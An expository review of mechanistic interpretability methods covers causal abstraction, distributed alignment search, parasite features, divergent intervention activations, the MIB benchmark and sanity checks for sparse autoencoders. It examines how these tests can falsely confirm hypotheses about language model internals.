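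These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail, because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, but one layer is enough to show how it works. The network can be any that performs the hierarchical equality task on four values, each 0 or 1. Suppose we want to show that it stores B₂, which records whether the second pair matches. The 16 possible inputs produce 16 activations. Our map gives each activation a code made of two copies of a number that identifies the input. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gets the code (14, 14), and (1, 1, 0, 0) gets (12, 12). We then declare that the first coordinate holds B₂. In a sense it does, because that number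 determines whether the second pair matches.

Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (12, 14). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activation it maps back to. The algorithm takes B₂ from input 12, whose second pair matches, and the rest from input 14, whose first pair matches, so it predicts yes. We pick any unused activation that makes the network output yes. We can treat the other 239 mixed codes the same way, which brings the IIA to 100%.

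This map is a list of answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce both outputs. A rotation can't contain such a list, because once we have chosen the rotation, the two original activations determine the result of each swap.

### Perfect scores in random networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. To find out, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network in place of the usual rotation.

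One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest ever learn the task, but all four reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

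This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. That assumption matters for ordinary runs, because translating an unaltered activation through the map and back leaves it unchanged, so the network's mistakes remain. IIA scores the outputs after swaps, where the map has much more freedom to change them.

The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later, and linear maps came close to it only at the end of training. So as the network got better at the task, simpler maps could score well.

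The hierarchical equality task gave similar results. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. In trained networks, linear maps could find the two comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so it may not show where the network makes the comparisons.

The non-linear maps failed to confirm one wrong algorithm, in which the network stores the identity of the first object. Its score stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. This is weak evidence that the test can reject wrong algorithms, because further experiments suggested that the layer does contain the object's identity and that the map was too small to use it.

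Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores in another way, but if they allow every map, they can confirm almost anything. Hewitt and Liang faced the same choice with probes, and nobody has found a principled way to trade a probe's simplicity against its accuracy. The results for the largest Pythia model seem to favour linear maps, since the scores of these maps rose with the model's accuracy. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

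### Rocks and walls

Philosophers made similar arguments decades before anyone applied them to language models. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states at four successive moments p, q, r and s. If we define A as "p or r" and B as "q or s", the rock goes through A, B, A, B too. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it would have the same structure as the program.

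A common reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that a computer must also be disposed to behave correctly in situations that never arise. Putnam's rock matches the machine's actual history, but this doesn't show what the rock would have done if the machine had started in state B. Causal abstraction seems to include this requirement, because the algorithm has to predict the results of interventions.

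Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the reply isn't enough by itself. Putnam's argument required a system with a different state for every moment and the freedom to group those states afterwards. The theorem similarly requires a different activation for every input and freedom in choosing the map, but it also covers interventions. To exclude such cases, we have to restrict which maps are allowed. Under Geiger and colleagues' revised definition of implementation, researchers have to state the restriction, but the definition doesn't specify which one is right.

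### Linear maps can be fooled too

Going back to linear maps would avoid the problem of a list of answers, but researchers would miss some variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also confirm a false hypothesis.

Their main example is the absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". In the example, a normal English language model has one extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can connect it to the direction in the model that controls the number of the verb.

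To see how, let the first coordinate of an activation be the gender neuron and the second its position along the number direction. The model writes "is" if the second coordinate is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" is at (−1, −1) and "the woman" is at (1, −1), since both are singular. A linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h_new = h_o + (r · (h_c − h_o))w

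As before, h_o is the original activation and h_c the counterfactual one. The only requirement is that r · w = 1. If we choose r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5), the swaps come out like this:

| Original | Counterfactual | Activation after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | The woman | (1, 2) | are |
| The woman | The man | (−1, −4) | is |
| The man | Another man | (−1, −1) | is |

The swaps make gender appear to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that changes the output, in a way the network doesn't.

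A false confirmation is harder to get with a rotation, because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. The closest it comes here is with a direction halfway between the two axes, which moves "the man" to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". But if the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3, the same rotation would move "the man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model would output "are". Sutter and colleagues proved that parasites exist for both kinds of map under certain conditions. For rotations, the irrelevant property has to separate the activations by a wide margin. For general linear maps, which can amplify a small difference, the main condition is that the inputs within each class lie close together.

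Real models have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, though not a spare gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues looked for the parasite in pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates. They trained this combined map on 400 pairs of sentences, and it controlled the verb on new pairs. In Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for an ordinary rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation and the more flexible map both multiplied the odds by about 12. Genuine agreement has a stronger effect, as swapping grammatical number itself in pythia-1b multiplied the odds by about 74.

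### Carrying the one

The hypothesis that gender determines verb number in English is implausible, and the model's ordinary output contradicts it, because the model writes "the woman is". A parasite is more likely to mislead researchers when the hypothesis is plausible and fits the model's behaviour.

Sutter and colleagues found a case like this in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. One hypothesis in a public benchmark was that models add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and store whether to carry a one. If Llama works this way, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that gave the predicted answers.

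Sutter and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt the otherwise reasonable conclusion that Llama stores the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate. First, they retrained the map so that the carry would change the answer by some other amount. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the total by 7, so the map could clearly attach the carry to an effect the researcher chose.

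Second, they removed the two-dimensional subspace identified with the map. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. Later layers can sometimes make up for a missing part, so this doesn't quite prove that Llama never uses the subspace. It also doesn't rule out a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form. But together, the two results are good evidence that the subspace used in the successful swaps is not that variable.

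They also suggest plotting what the model does at each point in the subspace. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the two parasites, both classes of input lie in a neutral region, and the direction that separates them is perpendicular to the one that changes the output.

The weak point in this account is the claim that the two directions are unrelated. The paper defines "unrelated" only informally, and the claim might be hard to establish for a less familiar task. Gender and verb number are an easy case because we already know English grammar.

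### An earlier illusion

Parasite features extend an idea that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. In their version, one direction separates the inputs, but later layers don't use it. A second direction can change the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between the two uses the first to activate the second. The output changes as predicted, although the network never uses this route without the swap.

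Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention isn't misleading just because it involves them. They also argued that the illusion might come from particular ways of evaluating the intervention. (Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, was an author of both papers.)

That reply is weaker against parasites, which don't need an ignored direction or a dormant one. Llama might well use a topic direction for some other purpose, and every English model uses the direction for verb number all the time. A parasite is false because of the connection between these two directions.

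### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and Makelov's dormant direction is one example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose all the activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of an activation at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. In practice, the paper reports unusual activations after three common kinds of intervention, including DAS and replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

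Moving an activation outside its normal range is often harmless. The unusual part may have no effect on the next layer, or the next layer may respond only to whether some value is positive, so an unusual combination of values has the same effect as a normal one.

The paper also gives a small network in which the unusual activation does matter. The network has three neurons after the layer where the researcher intervenes, and it outputs A if any of them is active and B otherwise. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The researcher takes the average difference between the A and B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B activation to see whether the output changes to A.

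| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

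Both interventions succeed, but the first works only by activating the third neuron, which is inactive on every normal input. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network usually produces A. An intervention can also have harmful effects that appear only later. In an extended version of this network, the newly active neuron changes the answer to a third class, C, but only in certain contexts.

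One remedy is to train the map to keep swapped activations close to normal ones. The paper does this by averaging natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, then penalising the swapped activations' distance from that average. With a small penalty, DAS on a seven-billion-weight Llama model produced activations closer to normal and kept its IIA. A smaller distance is not a guarantee, though, because a small change in the wrong direction can activate an otherwise inactive neuron.

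### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions went through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted the pathways themselves. They did this in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The planted pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could change the answer if an intervention pushed the model out of its normal state. Switching the pathways off then showed which interventions had depended on them.

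Measuring how far the altered activation lies from ordinary ones failed badly as a way to catch these cases. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through a planted pathway usually produced activations closer to ordinary ones than interventions that worked through the model's own mechanism. One likely reason is that a small push can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

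Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens afterwards:

1. Record the range of every later neuron on ordinary runs that end in the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force each of those neurons to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

If most of it disappears, the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. A change in a direction that later layers ignore is harmless and scores zero.

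The table gives the chance that each method rates a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks. In the last column, the pathway used 128 neurons that each stayed within their normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

| Method | Some neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
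| Distance from the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keeping later neurons in their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving them towards ordinary combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen designed those pathways to be visible to this kind of test. In the last column, which is more informative, no method was reliable across models and tasks.

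When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with visible planted pathways present, 81–100% of its successes got most of their effect from a pathway. On the agreement task, DAS mostly did not use the pathways in GPT-2 because the model's own signal was strong enough, but in Qwen 47–76% of successes relied mainly on them. When the researchers kept DAS from using the part of the activation where the genuine signal was strongest, it still succeeded 12–26% of the time on GPT-2's pronoun task with the visible pathways, and every success relied mainly on them. Someone who saw only the success rates would have thought that the variable was there.

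When DAS could use the whole activation, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pathway-driven successes on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS couldn't reach the genuine signal, nearly all its remaining successes were still false despite the penalty.

These results show how DAS behaves when a convenient shortcut exists. Liu and Chen made the shortcuts convenient on purpose, so they also ran their test on the unmodified models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exceptions came from Qwen when they restricted DAS to part of the activation. About 30% of its successes on agreement then looked suspicious, although there is no known answer to check them against.

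This is fairly good news for ordinary uses of DAS, and it fits Wu and colleagues' view that the illusion is less of a threat in practice. But the same test caught at most 2.6% of false successes when only the combination of neurons was unusual, so it could easily have missed others. It may also miss parasites altogether. In the gender example, the swap gives "the man" a feminine, plural activation much like the one the model would produce for "the women", so a test for unusual activity has nothing to detect.

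### Predicting new cases

A good general reply from supporters of causal abstraction is that a true account of a network should also predict what happens in new cases. How well this works depends on what is new about the cases and what the account has to predict.

Testing on held-out examples works well against a map that contains a list of answers, provided the examples differ from the training data in a way the map couldn't have covered in advance. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map for indirect objects got a low IIA. It had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual practice of holding back some examples isn't enough.

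In small artificial networks, *Addressing divergent representations* trained a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 runs, accuracy on the new group tended to be lower when the swaps produced activations further from normal, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

Testing on new words doesn't expose a parasite, however. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. They then tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from its training. Replacing "breakfast" with "concert" in the map's chosen coordinate should have made "positive" more likely, whatever the review said. Across such swaps, the odds of the predicted judgement rose about 37-fold on average. Both halves of a parasite carry over to new words because they are real regularities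 in the network. Llama distinguishes food from entertainment, and it has a direction for sentiment.

A harder test is to predict what the network will do when nobody intervenes. Jing Huang and colleagues made such predictions for unfamiliar versions of a task, using variables located with linear maps. Their predictions are a strong answer to the theorem, because linear maps can't store a list of answers, and a list wouldn't cover unfamiliar inputs anyway. Hidden pathways can't inflate the predictions either, because they are inactive when nobody intervenes.

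Checking a hypothesis's predictions against the model's outputs is only a partial answer to parasites. The gender hypothesis fails immediately, because it predicts "the woman are". But the carry hypothesis predicts correct sums, and Llama nearly always gives them. To test it, we would need to look at Llama's mistakes. When Llama fails to carry, the map's coordinate should indicate "no carry" if Llama uses it, but "carry" if it merely separates problems that have a carry from those that don't. Even a successful prediction wouldn't prove that Llama uses the coordinate, because a direction can predict whether a model will succeed without being part of how it succeeds.

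Researchers can also check whether the search succeeds where it should fail. Hewitt and Liang did this for probes by training them on random labels, and researchers can do the same for DAS by searching for a carry that adds 7 instead of 1. If the map does as well with an absurd effect as with the hypothesised one, its success is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network is another useful control, although it wouldn't catch a false match that depends on directions the network learned in training.

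These tests support Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama adds months better than they support the carry variable. Feucht and colleagues used rotations and backed up their IIA scores by copying the sum into a different task and by checking it when Llama got the month wrong. Switching off the few neurons that write the sum also made Llama much worse at addition, whereas removing the supposed carry made almost no difference.

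## Whether discovered features match variables known to matter

A structure-first method doesn't start from a hypothesis, so it can't confirm a false one in this way. But it can miss variables that the network uses. Researchers can check for this when they have good reason to think that a network uses some variable. They run the method without using that knowledge, then check whether a few of the units it finds carry the variable.

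### Five tasks with hypothesised variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies this check to several methods. One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. The other half, which is relevant here, covers five tasks for which researchers have a hypothesis about the model's intermediate variables.

| Task | Hypothesised variables | Models |
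|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object | Position of the right option, then its letter | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
| Multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren | The same | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| Two-digit addition | Whether to carry a one | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| Facts about cities | Continent, country and language | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
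| Saying who receives something | Position and identity of the giver | GPT-2 small |

The tests are interchange interventions, and Mueller and colleagues chose the pairs of inputs so that swapping different variables should produce different answers. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D, and the other question labels them J to M and its second option is correct. Swapping in the position of that correct option should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer K. For cities, replacing the continent must change how the model completes "Paris is on the continent of" but not its answer about the city's language.

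Mueller and colleagues compared five kinds of unit: the whole activation (the crudest), neurons, principal components, the latents of publicly available SAEs, and the subspace that DAS learns for the variable. For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, they trained a mask that selects which units to swap.

The table gives a selection of the scores. Each is an interchange-intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

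| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position, science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
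| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Sixteen combinations of variable and model have a score for every kind of unit. DAS has the highest average in 15 of them, and neurons have a higher average than SAE latents in all 16. If we look only at the best layer, SAE latents score one point higher than neurons in three cases.

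The carry scores are better evidence about whether the models have a carry variable than about how well the methods work. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma scores as no better than chance and suggest that the models may have no carry variable. That would fit with the number circles and the false carry described earlier for Llama. A low score shouldn't count against a method if the variable isn't there, so the test's reliability depends on the evidence that the variable exists.

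The position and city scores are more informative, and the city task suggests one reason why SAEs do badly. A latent for Paris might encode its country, continent and language together, much as the latent for Albert Einstein combined several pieces. The mask can only swap the whole latent, so it couldn't swap the continent alone. DAS can choose a direction that doesn't match any single latent. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't break the failures down by latent.

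Most of these tests are older than MIB. In 2024, researchers scored dictionaries on models trained to play board games, where the variables are facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. The city task comes from RAVEL, a benchmark from the same year. The giver-and-receiver task comes from earlier work that traced the behaviour to particular attention heads in GPT-2. MIB has no SAE scores for that task, but DAS had the lowest error on both of its variables.

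### Why DAS has an advantage

DAS learns its subspace by maximising the benchmark's own score for the variable being tested. An SAE learns its latents without any information about which variables, such as answer position or continent, will be tested. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a "skyline", a high mark against which to measure methods that work without a hypothesis. We would expect its lead over SAEs even if SAEs were very good.

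The mask lets SAEs use the hypothesis, but only to choose among latents that are already fixed. For the colour questions, the mask is also trained on only about a hundred examples, which may be too few to choose well among thousands of latents.

The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is much fairer, because both had a mask trained on the same examples for the same variable. I think it is also more damaging to SAEs. An SAE needs a large amount of extra training to find units that are supposed to be better than the neurons the network already has, and on these variables that training didn't help.

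A fair comparison of DAS and SAEs would have to separate finding the units from scoring them. One way is to give both methods the same number of labelled pairs and measure how their scores rise as that number grows. A dictionary that already contained the right latents should do well with very few pairs, whereas DAS has to run a new search for each variable. The comparison should also include false hypotheses and networks with random weights, because a flexible search can score well on those too. Ideally, researchers would choose the variables only after the dictionaries were finished, so that the dictionaries' designers couldn't tune them to the test.

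A public competition later in 2025 did little to settle the matter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the half about variables. That team submitted two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. The simpler one raised the average score in Llama from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carry, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

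The gap between DAS and SAEs widened, but nobody submitted a new dictionary that might have narrowed it. Arad and colleagues also warn that the more flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but the competition had no control that could rule out this possibility.

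### Steering and probing

SAEs also did poorly in two other comparisons from 2025. *AxBench* tested methods in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights on steering, which means getting the model to talk about a chosen topic or avoid it, and on detecting whether a passage contains a given concept. SAEs lagged behind other methods on both tasks. Well-written prompts were the most reliable way to steer, with retraining the model close behind, and simple statistics of the activations were best at detection.

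Steering is an indirect test of whether a dictionary contains the right units. A researcher has to choose a latent and decide what it represents before steering with it, so a wrong label can make steering fail even if the dictionary contains a suitable latent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* focused on probing. SAE latents sometimes worked better than other probe inputs on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

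This is unsurprising in one respect, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can only give a probe that information in a more convenient format. But if individual latents matched the concepts people care about, that format should help the probe quite a lot, and the study didn't find a large benefit.

### Dictionaries with random parts

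Even a good score may not show that an SAE has found the network's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts could barely learn or couldn't learn at all. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found those features, these SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones.

In one version, every latent's direction stayed fixed at a random value. In the second, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust each latent's threshold but not the pattern it responds to.

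These results are for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent. The editing column gives the score on a version of the city task. This score is the average of how often an edit changes the chosen fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
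|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version whose directions were kept near random ones also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Its latents had plausible labels, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

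Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs. No single random version comes close on every test, because the best probing score and the best editing score come from different versions. In 30 comparisons across several layers, models and types of SAE, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time, and it was significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

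The most successful version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a perpendicular direction that training is free to choose. Such a latent can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part, the probing score was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. So the learned part doesn't account for most of the performance.

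The editing test is also flawed. An edit that does nothing never changes the chosen fact but always leaves the others alone, so it scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the random versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one at that layer.

These results undermine a common argument for the structure-first approach, that latents with clear labels and good benchmark scores must be the network's own units. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The results don't show that trained SAEs have failed to find real features, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs as such.

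### Planting the features

Researchers can avoid the argument about tests by constructing the activations themselves, so that they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and activated about 20 of them at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four explained 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

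The top-k SAE's success shows that these features could be found, at least when they were equally common. But its advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where versions with random parts again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, planted features for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether two networks with the same features would look alike, so they simulated pairs of networks that compress the same features into fewer neurons in different ways. If the compressions are random and unrelated, the expected similarity of the activations is about

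m / (m + n)

for n features and m neurons. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that is about 0.09, although the two networks represent exactly the same things. Two networks that share only some of their features can even look more alike than two that share all of them, if the second pair is more compressed.

The features are still recoverable if they are sparse enough. The number of dimensions, m, has to be at least roughly k ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. Korznikov and colleagues' test needs about 101 dimensions by this rule and has 100, so it is near the limit and probably harder than necessary.

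Liu and colleagues then compared a supervised SAE, trained using the planted features, with an unsupervised SAE, trained only on the activations. With enough neurons, the supervised SAE raised the similarity to nearly 1. The unsupervised SAE's latents gave a much higher similarity than the raw activations did, but it stayed below the supervised result. Liu and colleagues call this recovery partial in one place and say in another that it covers most of the loss.

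Liu and colleagues' result is more favorable to SAEs than Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, but it comes from a weaker test. They measured similarity with a linear regression, which can combine latents freely, so latents that each mix two planted features could score as well as latents that each match one. The unsupervised SAEs also had the correct number of latents, which nobody knows for a real network.

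Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement between DINO and CLIP, two families of image models. For most pairs of layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly, so that each model's latents also had to reconstruct the other model's activations, and this training accounts for some of the improvement.

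### Variables with a weak signal

SAEs may also miss a variable because it accounts for little of the activation's variance. Suppose a layer holds two independent yes-or-no variables. One appears as 3 or −3 along the first direction, and the other as 1 or −1 along the second. The next layer uses only their signs, so both variables matter equally to the output. But the first accounts for 90% of the variance, so a summary that kept only the main direction of variation would lose the second variable completely.

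Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that training produces imbalances like this. They trained small networks to give two answers about a list of 32 ones and zeros: an easy one, the value of one entry, and a hard one, whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists, and the last layer computed both from the same activations.

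The easy variable nevertheless dominated those activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar network in which the easy variable explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. When the 2024 researchers kept only the two main components of one network's activations, the network still got every easy answer right but was at chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on those.

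The network used the hard variable. Pushing the activation along that variable's direction flipped the hard answer without changing the easy one, and this took a smaller push than the easy variable needed, as in the example with 3 and 1.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy variables first. Training a network on the hard answer before the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard variable can be computed in many ways. Like the two XOR algorithms, these methods use different intermediate variables, and the activations may track those variables more strongly than the answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard answer first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of the four entries.

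Factors other than complexity also affect how much variance a variable takes up. A variable that was on in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one that was on in half of them. In transformers, whatever had to be output first tended to take up more variance. The bias towards easy variables also had exceptions. One kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some training settings produced a slight bias towards hard variables.

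In the 2025 paper's comparisons, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look especially similar to one another. A researcher who relied on such comparisons could wrongly conclude that two networks compute the same things when they share only the easy part.

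Neither paper tested SAEs, but an SAE's reconstruction error also measures missing variance. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could therefore score well while missing a variable that accounts for 5% of it. The results with planted features suggest the same risk, since most of the SAEs found only the common features. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that harder variables tended to have sparser representations, which could make them easier for an SAE to pick out. Training SAEs on these networks would be necessary to find out which effect is larger.

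This problem affects DAS and parameter decomposition less because they evaluate a unit by its effect on the output, but anyone using DAS has to think of the hard variable first.

### Better dictionaries or better tests

Defenders of SAEs can reply that all of this concerns current dictionaries and tests, and that better ones would close the gap. Their point about tests has good support. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of them could give lower scores the longer an SAE trained, so an untrained SAE could look better than a trained one.

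He also trained 12 SAEs, using four versions of one design and three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between versions, and four of those seven only measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best for each seed. Researchers who use these scores to improve SAEs may therefore be responding to noise.

This weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones. For probing with a single latent, Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035. In the earlier table, trained directions and fixed random ones differ by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which helps, but such a coarse test would still have trouble detecting a modest advantage for trained SAEs. The most reliable test Chanin found uses 113 probing datasets instead of five.

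Zhang and Wang suggest another change, which is to give more weight to the latents that dominate an SAE's activity. In the SAEs they studied, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. A researcher who plans to build explanations from these latents has good reason to check them carefully. But if Lampinen and colleagues are right, a variable can matter a great deal while contributing little activity, and a score weighted this way would barely change if that variable were missing.

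Some recent evidence suggests that SAEs offer better units for certain purposes. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that when they weakened the relevant units instead of switching them off, SAEs allowed more precise control over concepts than the model's own activations. Their best method, which uses each unit's typical activity when a concept is present, removed concepts effectively and did the least damage to the model's predictions of other text. Researchers must specify which concept to remove, so the method combines a structure-first dictionary with a task-first choice of target.

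*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) includes the kind of control that Korznikov and colleagues asked for. The task is to match mathematical statements written for different proof-checking programs, such as Lean and Metamath, using a language model's activations. SAE latents did better than the raw activations when rare latents were given more weight. A random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and weighting did worse than the raw activations on every task, so the learned latents contributed to the improvement.

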